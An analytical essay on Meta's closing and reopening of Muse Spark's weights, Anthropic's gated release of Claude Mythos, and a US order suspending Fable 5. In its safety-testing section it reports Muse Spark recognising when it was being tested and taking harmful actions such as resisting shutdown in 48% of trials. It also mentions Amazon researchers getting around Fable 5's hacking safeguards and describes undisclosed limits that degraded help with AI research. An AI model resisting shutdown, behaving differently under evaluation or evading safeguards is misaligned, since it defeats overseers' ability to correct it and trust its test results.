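Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and disappointed most people who tried it. Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions to raise the model's benchmark scores, according to Kahn (2026) in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. The Greek newspaper To Vima attributes Meta's change of strategy to the model's poor reception.

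In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Meta also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its first chief AI officer and put him in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang and Zuckerberg then recruited researchers from rival labs with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta's capital spending, most of it on data centres and their equipment, rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it forecast spending of at least $115 billion for the year.

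Zuckerberg had by then qualified his support for openness. At the end of July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, because superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would raise new safety concerns (Nolan, 2025). That week he also told investors that some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to run, and wondered whether sharing those would mainly help competitors. He gave these safety and commercial reasons for closing models more than eight months before Meta closed one.

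Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 through its AI app and website, and offered a private API preview to selected partners. Kahn observed that this made it even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold, since few people could use it outside Meta's products. Meta said it hoped to release later versions openly. Wang said the results of safety tests had made this one unsuitable for open release.

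### What Meta tested

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, partly supports Wang. Under Meta's safety framework, a model is "high risk" if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of several scenarios that lead to catastrophe. In one, a small group with little or moderate skill succeeds at the complex work needed to make a biological or chemical weapon. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark without safeguards would contribute substantially to such a scenario, so it rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons. With safeguards, the rating fell to "moderate or lower", which the framework requires for release.

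Meta gave Muse Spark the lower rating for hacking and loss of control. The model was worse at hacking than its competitors. It solved 65% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

To limit biological and chemical risks, Meta trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests and monitored users for repeated attempts and suspicious patterns over long periods. The model refused 98% of dangerous requests on one biological benchmark, compared with 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Neither safeguard remains effective once the weights are public. If Meta had published the weights unchanged, Muse Spark would probably have returned to the high-risk rating. Wang's explanation follows from Meta's framework, which would have forbidden releasing a model with that rating.

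But Meta had not tested an open release. It designed its assessment for a model whose weights would stay on its own computers, so it left out malicious fine-tuning, the method OpenAI had used on gpt-oss. It also put off a full assessment of whether the model could help experts develop novel biological weapons until a wider deployment required one. Meta did run some tests on a version without safety training, which gives an idea of what an attacker could get by removing the refusals.

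Meta also compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on tasks close to the real work of acquiring, producing and using such weapons. Higher scores mean greater ability.

| Tasks | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

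Anyone could already download model A, which matched or beat Muse Spark on two of the three sets of tasks. Judging by these figures, releasing Muse Spark's weights would have added some danger in chemistry and little elsewhere. A lab could still refuse to release a model because of its absolute danger, even if similar models were already available. Meta's framework seems to work this way, since its threshold concerns what a deployment could contribute to a catastrophe.

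The report is less independent as evidence for two reasons. Wang was one of the two main decision-makers on the risk ratings, together with Meta's director of alignment and risk. Meta also published the framework in April 2026, the same month as the model. The framework replaced a less rigorous one that predated Muse Spark, but outsiders had not seen the new version before then.

Tests also raised concerns about Muse Spark's own behaviour. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark more often recognised that it was being tested than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta tested whether models given a task would take harmful actions, such as resisting shutdown. Muse Spark did so 48% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta concluded that neither result justified holding back the launch, and it did not cite either as a reason for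 keeping the weights closed.

### The commercial reasons for closing

Meta had spent heavily on the people and machines behind Muse Spark, and a free model brings in no revenue directly. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, describe a shift at Meta towards models it could keep proprietary and charge for. The private preview in April was an early sign of this. On 9 July, three months after declining to give the first model away, Meta launched its successor as a paid product with an API for outside developers, as announced in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*.

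The prices of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, suggest that Meta also keeps the weights closed to collect customers' data, which it can't get from copies running on other people's computers. Willison noted that Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, but only $0.10 and $0.20 to customers who let it use their data to improve its products. Meta evidently values the data highly enough to give discounts of 92% on input and 95% on output.

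Meta may also have wanted to hide its methods. Its researchers had spent nine months rebuilding the model's design and training, and they claimed to match the older Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Publishing the weights would have shown competitors the new design. But Muse Spark was not ahead of those competitors, so Meta had less of a lead to protect than OpenAI or Anthropic. *Life After Llama*, an article on the launch, judged the model good at health questions and images but behind in coding and in agentic work, where a model does long tasks by itself.

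Meta would probably have kept Muse Spark closed in April even if it had cared only about profit. It could not undo publishing the weights, the paid product was coming, and the company lost little by waiting except goodwill among developers. The closed release is therefore weak evidence for Wang's explanation, although the safety report gives it real support.

### The August promises

On 10 August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) confirms that it has the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which allows nearly any use. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this an improvement on Llama's "janky" licences. Meta was giving up little revenue, since customers who needed a larger model still had to come to Meta.

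More surprisingly, Meta also promised to open the weights of "a version of" Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). It had launched that model with closed weights only five days earlier (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026).

Zuckerberg defended both decisions in a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which critics derided as fantastical, according to Fortune (2026). He rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe, and called instead for a balance of power, with superintelligence in everyone's hands. He also argued that American open models had to become the best in the world because Chinese ones, from DeepSeek and Moonshot among others, were getting close to the American frontier (reported in Nolan (2026), *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). He opposed restricting foreign open models,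 and Meta had backed a letter in July in the wider dispute over such restrictions.

The essay asked Washington for help that would benefit Meta whether or not it published anything. In a passage quoted by the radio station WDEZ, Zuckerberg complained that American labs must comply with "many additional restrictions on training data" and wanted the government to reduce them. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reported that he also defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had been lobbying for protection against large-scale distillation. A company behind the leaders has more to gain from distilling their models than to lose from others distilling its own.

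The argument about China may be right even though Meta has an interest in these policies. American developers who want an open model may well choose a Chinese one if no American model is as good. But this was already true when Meta closed Muse Spark in April, and DeepSeek had made the problem obvious more than a year earlier. Competition with China may therefore be a sincere reason for openness in general, but it doesn't explain why Meta changed course in August.

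Meta's business plans explain the timing somewhat better. In his essay, Zuckerberg promised free versions for billions of people and an auction in which those who wanted more would bid for compute. Under that plan, Meta would make money from computing capacity and from a personal assistant tied to its apps, and neither depends entirely on keeping weights secret. Patience read the reopening as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware the company does not control. Meta also needed a way to stand out, because its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

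### What Meta published in October

Meta kept the promise on 15 October, a little over nine weeks after making it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, that runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the model Meta had been selling since August.

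It was a slightly different model, however. Meta gave it additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks, then evaluated it and concluded that it met the thresholds for release. The company published detailed results with the weights and promised a full evaluation report later. In its announcement, Meta mentioned strong safeguards but not whether anyone had tried to train them away, which is the most important test for a downloadable model.

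The licence also lets Meta keep some commercial control. Unlike Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open has Meta's own licence, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers, though evidently not all, use it for free. One day after the release, *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price list from ModelIndex.ai, showed five hosting companies charging $1.25 and $4.25, the same as Meta's price for version 1.2. Hosts of open-weight models can normally undercut the developer. These hosts may have been paying Meta a fee, or they may have copied its price on the first day.

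By then Meta had better models to sell. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September without deciding whether to publish the weights. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wang considered the model competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of every Chinese model. Meta had also launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced system it intends to keep proprietary. Wang gave security and performance as the reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

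### Was the April explanation true?

The danger Meta cited in April remained in July, when Meta (2026) could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1, without safeguards, was high risk in hacking as well as in biology and chemistry. Version 1.2 improved on 1.1, so the model Meta opened in October was probably more capable of harm, before safeguards, than the one it had called unsuitable for opening.

Better safeguards could account for the difference, but further training can usually remove a model's refusals easily, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss had shown. Meta did add safety training, and the nine weeks between promise and release gave it time to do this properly, although it also used that time to make the model run on Apple's computers and other hardware. Unless Meta made the safeguards survive further training, an attacker with the October weights could recover most of what they were meant to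 block.

Meta might instead have reasoned that Chinese open models had become so capable that one more would add little danger. That argument is reasonable, but by the same standard Meta had only a modest reason to stay closed in April, when the comparison already showed an open model matching Muse Spark on most of the weapons tasks. If Meta was judging a model's danger regardless of what else was available, the case for the October release depends on safeguards that still work after people download the model.

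Zuckerberg promised the weights before Meta had announced any results for the altered version. He said that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria and check releases against them, which could have stopped a dangerous release. But Meta had closed a model four months earlier because of its test results, so one might have expected it to wait for new results before naming a date.

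Wang's explanation is therefore partly believable. Meta had not prepared Muse Spark for open release, and its framework would probably have forbidden publishing the model as it stood. The explanation is much less convincing as the whole reason, because commercial interest predicts both the closure and the reversal. Meta kept its newest model closed while it was launching a paid API, then published a ten-week-old one when it had something better to sell. The promised evaluation report could change this assessment if it shows that Meta's testers tried to make the October model dangerous through malicious fine-tuning and failed.

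## Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and gave access to about 50 organisations instead of putting it on general sale. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* called it the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, but OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time. In April 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was $30 billion, and the company was reportedly preparing to go public (Nolan, 2026, *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*).

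Anthropic said it was holding Claude Mythos back because of the model's skill at hacking. Critics suspected that the company had too few chips to serve it, wanted to stop rivals from copying it, or wanted publicity. Nine weeks later Anthropic put a version of the model on general sale, so an explanation has to account for both the initial restriction and the later release.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

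An attacker breaking into a system through its software must find a flaw, then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software's makers never intended. The most valuable flaws are "zero-days", which the makers don't yet know about. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview's abilities and tests, states that the model could find zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers with little human help, and could often write working exploits for them.

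The clearest comparison between Mythos Preview and an older model used the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found a number of flaws in Firefox 147 but had exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then tested both models on 50 groups of crashes that Opus had found. Each model had five attempts per group to make the browser's JavaScript engine run the attacker's own code. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus. Nearly all its successes depended on the same two flaws, but it still did better when Anthropic removed them. It could exploit four different flaws, while Opus could exploit only one, and did so unreliably. The test left out the sandbox that normally confines malicious code inside the browser, so a real attack would have been harder.

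Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provided the most important independent check. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any. The institute also tested it on simulated networks, where an attacker has to carry out a long series of steps without help. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", simulates a network that controls industrial equipment.

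The institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table shows how many times out of ten attempts each model completed the whole attack.

| Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, early version | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

These networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences.

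The difference between the two versions explains much of the argument about whether Anthropic exaggerated Mythos's capabilities. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos in the institute's tests, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without any obvious catastrophe. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that some of these comparisons used the early version of Mythos, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The organisations Anthropic admitted in April had the stronger version.

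Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that this version of Claude Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure skill at exploiting flaws, so they are good evidence of a jump in that skill but provide little evidence about skill at finding flaws.

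It's much less clear that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also paying for a lot of searching in those months, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. AISLE, a security startup, said some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools.

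Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview on par with elite human researchers. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos mainly saved people time by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic called its gated-access programme Project Glasswing. The outside launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* mentions over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Opus 4.6. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in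 credits to cover the partners' use and $4 million in donations to groups working on open-source security.

The terms allowed partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their use with classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests, but did not block anything, because defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers. For future models on general sale, according to the system card, Anthropic planned to block plainly malicious requests, such as writing a computer worm. In many or most cases it would also block risky work with some honest uses, such as developing exploits.

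Neither the law nor Anthropic's own rules required the limited release. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* notes that the company was under no obligation to hold the model back. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. The review under that policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misbehaviour by the model and the automation of AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Anthropic therefore chose to limit the release because of a danger that its framework did not make a condition of release, which leaves more room for a commercial motive.

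Misbehaviour could have been a separate reason for caution. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it let its own staff use Mythos Preview widely, because it feared the model would damage internal systems. It described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model, meaning the one that most reliably behaved as intended. It also said the model probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment of any it had built, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it acts recklessly. Still, the system card attributes the decision to withhold the model "largely" to its hacking skills, and giving 50 outside organisations access would have been an odd response to doubts about its behaviour.

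### Danger to software

The security argument for the limited release is that giving Mythos Preview first to the companies that maintain software lets them repair it before attackers have a similar tool. Mowshowitz argued that if Anthropic had sold the model to anyone with a credit card, attackers would have had zero-day exploits for almost all the world's software, causing "chaos".

Amodei said in a public conversation with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, on 5 May that Mythos had found almost 300 flaws in Firefox, where an earlier model had found about 20, and that Anthropic knew of tens of thousands elsewhere. The company had not announced many of them because only a small fraction had been fixed. He guessed that other American labs were one to three months behind and Chinese models perhaps six to 12 (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question about whether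 the AI cyber*). On these figures, gated access could give defenders a head start of a few months at most.

Some people doubted the danger of Claude Mythos because so few outsiders could examine the model. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the labs, quoted a sceptic who thought the claims seemed overhyped and suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden". Marcus himself was less dismissive, and pointed out that a system can do harm without being generally intelligent. Rob Wiblin, who had presented an alarming video about Mythos for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, later put the chance that the model's hacking skills had been overstated at "50/50".

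The British tests and Epoch AI's index are evidence against part of this criticism. They show a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, which is the skill that most affects how quickly people have to install patches. An attacker can often work out the flaw from a published patch, and a model that reliably writes exploits would shorten the time between publication and attack. Dimon said that firms used to have a week or two to install a patch and now had minutes. Even if older models could find most of the flaws, Anthropic had a plausible security reason to restrict a model that was much better at exploiting them.

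If only a small fraction of the known flaws had been fixed by early May, many were probably still open when Anthropic released a public version five weeks later. Concern about the danger to software can explain that release only if something other than the repairs had made releasing it safer.

### Too little compute

The best evidence for a shortage of compute is a draft blog post about Mythos that Anthropic accidentally made public in March. The Information's *Anthropic’s Success Sparks Server Crunch* quotes the draft as calling Mythos "a large, compute-intensive model" that was "very expensive" to serve. Anthropic wrote that it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". The draft was meant for eventual publication, so it isn't as candid as a private email. But Anthropic wrote it before anyone had accused the company of using danger as an excuse, and it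 described an obstacle to general release that was unrelated to hacking.

Anthropic was also having trouble serving its existing customers. The Information reported that Anthropic's annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, and that its products had become less reliable because server capacity was not keeping up. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic would not release Mythos more widely until it could serve the model reliably. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that he shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but thought the company probably lacked the chips to offer Mythos at scale.

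OpenAI made the same point to its investors in a memo the day after the announcement, under the subject line "Compute is the ballgame" (Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). OpenAI put its own capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4, rising to three or four by the end of 2026. These estimates warrant caution because OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for investors as well as customers. The memo contained no new evidence about Mythos, but cited an analysis by Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, suggesting that a shortage may have affected the decision (Ghaffary, in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*). Thompson's *Anthropic’s New Model, The Mythos Wolf, Glasswing and Alignment* (2026) also counted genuine security concerns among Anthropic's motives. Because the memo relied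 on Thompson for its claim about Mythos, the two should count as a single inference by someone outside Anthropic.

Amodei has denied that compute was the reason, and *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the restriction was purely about safety. Anthropic's most quoted denial concerned only a plan to admit about 70 more organisations. At the end of April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the plan. Officials were worried about security and thought Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve more users without making the model less useful to the government (The Edge Singapore). Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and mentioned talks about "bringing additional parties in" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Anthropic may well have had enough chips for the expanded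 group of 120 organisations but not nearly enough for all its customers.

A chip shortage also affects how much Anthropic lost by restricting Mythos. Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* that a company with limited chips has to consider what else it could have done with them. If Anthropic's chips were already busy, running Mythos would have left less computing time for customers paying for Opus. Amodei has said that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially, but on this argument the loss was probably smaller than demand for the model would suggest. The restriction is then weaker evidence of sacrifice than it would be from a lab with spare chips.

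A shortage of chips doesn't explain the terms of access. A lab that had few chips and cared only about income could have charged more or capped each customer's use, and let customers use the model for whatever they valued most. Anthropic told its partners to use Mythos only for cybersecurity and paid for much of that use itself. It also admitted maintainers of free software, who are unlikely to pay the most.

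### OpenAI's gated models

In the same month, OpenAI was telling investors that it had plenty of compute. Yet Nolan reported on 10 April that OpenAI was planning a restricted release, similar to Anthropic's, for a separate product with advanced hacking skills. Epoch AI's review refers to a specialised model, GPT-5.5-cyber, and to OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which, like Glasswing, added to the money being spent on finding flaws. If OpenAI had the compute advantage it claimed, a lab did not need to be short of chips to restrict a model of this kind.

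The two companies, however, restricted different things. OpenAI sold its general-purpose GPT-5.5 and limited access to the specialised version, while Anthropic limited access to its flagship model for all uses, including ordinary work such as spreadsheets. Anthropic's model was better at writing exploits, which may justify some of the difference. The rest could be due to a lack of chips, as OpenAI suggested, or to a lack of safeguards good enough to separate ordinary requests from dangerous ones. Anthropic had not yet put such safeguards on a model this capable.

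OpenAI also had a commercial reason to copy the arrangement. Security teams at large companies are valuable customers, and after Glasswing they would have noticed if OpenAI offered nothing comparable.

### Protection from distillation

Gated access makes distillation harder, which would help Anthropic's revenue and fit its stated views on China. In an essay on competition with China, Anthropic argued that the United States already had the advantage and should decide "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". If Amodei's estimate of the Chinese labs' lag was right, every month without a public version could have preserved part of Anthropic's lead.

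Glasswing would have worked well against distillation. Anthropic knew every customer, monitored their use and had prohibited most of the general uses that someone copying the model would want to imitate. But these measures also make sense against hackers, and there is no direct evidence that distillation influenced the decision. Anthropic did not cite it as a reason in April, although it was willing to defend that motive in public and so had little cause to hide it.

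The June release is a bigger problem for this explanation. Anthropic could keep hackers from using some of the model's abilities by blocking requests about hacking, but a rival lab mostly wants to copy skill at coding and reasoning, which Anthropic sold to everyone in June. Nothing suggests that distillation had become less of a threat by then. At most, Anthropic may have welcomed two months' protection as a side effect.

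### Publicity before a share sale

As with GPT-2, the warning was good publicity, and Anthropic had unusual reasons to want it. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that Glasswing was responsible but also good brand-building, and that it "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". Several partners were also commercially important to Anthropic. Amazon and Google were investors, and both they and Microsoft sold Anthropic's models through their clouds. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic regarded JPMorgan's industry as a key customer.

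The writer Malik (2026) objected that Anthropic had named the model, controlled who could use it and decided "what story gets told about it". His complaint is fair for the first announcement, since most of the early evidence came from Anthropic. But within weeks the British government had published its own results, and partners had given their own accounts, including an unflattering one from the curl project. Letting outsiders examine the model would have been risky for a company interested only in hype.

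The publicity also cost Anthropic little. The $100 million in credits equaled little more than one day's revenue at April's rate of sales, and cost less than that to provide because the figure is at list price. The high price might also have made a later, cheaper version look like a bargain. Investors valued the company at about $380 billion when it announced Mythos and at $965 billion in a May funding round, according to mitchens84's summary of a Bloomberg interview. It isn't possible to say how much of that increase was due to Mythos, because revenue had already grown by 58% in March, before the announcement.

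Publicity therefore probably made the decision more attractive, but it doesn't explain the decision well by itself. Anthropic could have had most of the same attention, and sales as well, by releasing a model that beat its rivals on nearly every test. The publicity motive also fits almost anything Anthropic might have done next, since a longer restriction would have kept up the mystery and a quick release would have given investors something to buy.

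### Fable 5 and the end of the restriction

Anthropic widened access in stages. On 2 June it said it was adding about 150 organisations to Glasswing after several weeks of work with partners and the US government, and that partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). On 9 June it released two versions of an improved model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5 went to the organisations that already had access to the Preview. The US government suspended both within days, for reasons different from those behind the original restriction.

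Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in less than three months Anthropic had gone from saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling a public version. Fortune added that the release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share sale. Marcus also criticised the timing.

The first of three changes at Anthropic since April was the safeguards. Fable 5 had classifiers that stopped ordinary users from getting help with hacking or sensitive biology, and according to Anthropic's launch announcement, it passed some of these requests to a weaker model. *Behold Mythos!*, a guide to the release, lists the classifiers as a feature of Fable 5 only. Anthropic had said in the April system card that it would take similar steps before putting such a model on general sale, and it wrote that plan before it could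 have known how critics would interpret the release.

Anthropic also charged 60% less per token for Fable 5 than for Mythos Preview. It may have accepted a smaller profit on each request, but a price drop this large in two months is what one would expect if it had made the model "much more efficient", as the leaked draft had said it must.

Finally, Anthropic had found more compute. In the interview summarised by mitchens84, its president, Daniela Amodei, discussed a $1.25 billion-a-month deal with Elon Musk's xAI. The agreement with Google and Broadcom that Anthropic had cited in reply to OpenAI's memo would not have helped, because its 3.5 gigawatts were due to start arriving only in 2027 (Quartz). The xAI deal cost more than ten times as much a month as the total credits Anthropic had promised its Glasswing partners, so the company clearly thought it was short of capacity for its business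 as a whole.

By early May customers could buy GPT-5.5, a competing model that performed nearly as well as the early version of Mythos on the British institute's tests. Its availability reduced both the income Anthropic could expect from waiting and the danger that its own release would add, so it doesn't favour either the commercial or the national security explanation.

### The limits on AI research

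Anthropic also limited how much Fable 5 would help with AI research. The company did not disclose these limits at first, and later withdrew them. They are harder to defend as protection for the public than the limits on hacking.

There is a safety argument for the restrictions. Anthropic's framework treats it as a serious danger if AI compresses two years of AI progress into one, since capabilities could then advance faster than the work of making them safe. Anthropic had concluded in April that Mythos Preview was below this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but the company thought it had less than doubled the overall pace of progress, partly because researchers still had to wait for compute to test their ideas.

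But the staff who gave those estimates had been using the model for Anthropic's own research since February. Limiting outsiders' use slows rival labs, university researchers and people working on safety elsewhere, while Anthropic's own work continues at full speed. If faster AI research was the danger, it was most likely to happen in places like Anthropic, where researchers used the model every day. The limits would have reduced the danger only on the assumption that the world is safer with Anthropic ahead. Anthropic may sincerely believe that, but a company protecting its lead would want the same limits.

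The secrecy makes the commercial interpretation more likely. Anthropic announced its limits on hacking and biology, even though it had at least as much reason to worry that people would get around them. Customers who don't know about a limit can't switch suppliers because of it, or tell a deliberately weakened answer from a genuine failure. The withdrawal suggests that Anthropic did not consider the secret limits essential to selling Fable 5 safely. On the available evidence, they mainly protected Anthropic from its competitors, whatever its staff intended.

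### Danger and compute together

The best explanations for the limited release are a shortage of compute and the danger to software, and each explains facts the other does not. The shortage explains why people with no interest in hacking had to wait, why Anthropic wrote before the launch that Mythos needed to be more efficient, and why the price was much lower at general release. The danger explains why the first partners were mostly companies that maintain important software, why they could use the model only for security, and why the public version had classifiers that Anthropic had described in advance.

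The strongest evidence that danger was a real motive is that Anthropic kept restricting Mythos after the compute shortage eased, when a lab using danger purely as an excuse for the shortage would have had no reason to. After 9 June Anthropic was willing to serve Fable 5 to any paying customer, so lack of compute was no longer a reason to keep Mythos 5 from them. It still reserved Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for vetted partners. Months later it did the same with *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which is available only to approved cyber defenders and life scientists. The restriction probably costs Anthropic little, since most customers don't need to write exploits, but it does mean refusing some legitimate security work.

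Which of the two decided the timing is harder to determine. With enough chips, Anthropic might have released a safeguarded version in April, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, or the classifiers might not have been ready. Records of when Anthropic finished the classifiers and how much spare computing capacity it had that week would settle the question. Without those records, the evidence does not fully support Anthropic's claim that the restriction was purely about safety, because its own draft had given cost as a reason to wait.

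## The US government's order suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days when the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using it or Mythos 5. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had chosen their earlier restrictions themselves, and each stood to gain from them. The order cost Anthropic sales, so the company's commercial interest can't explain it. But the government may have had motives besides security, because it was already in court with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude.

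### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for labs to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Officials made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic notified the government several times that it would launch on 9 June. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that nobody objected.

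Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about another matter, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking capabilities of every lab's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

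The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and mentioned a national security threat without describing it. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

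Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks in passing that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It did give American customers a reason to oppose the order, but Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since one foreign engineer using an American firm's account would have put Anthropic in breach.

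Access returned in stages.

| Date (2026) | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Vetted Glasswing partners | General release |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | More than 100 US organisations on a government list | No customers |
| 1 July | The same US organisations, with talks on adding other partners | General release worldwide |

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed foreign staff at Anthropic and the listed organisations to use Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models. In return, DW reported, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick could reimpose the controls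 if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### How using a model became an export

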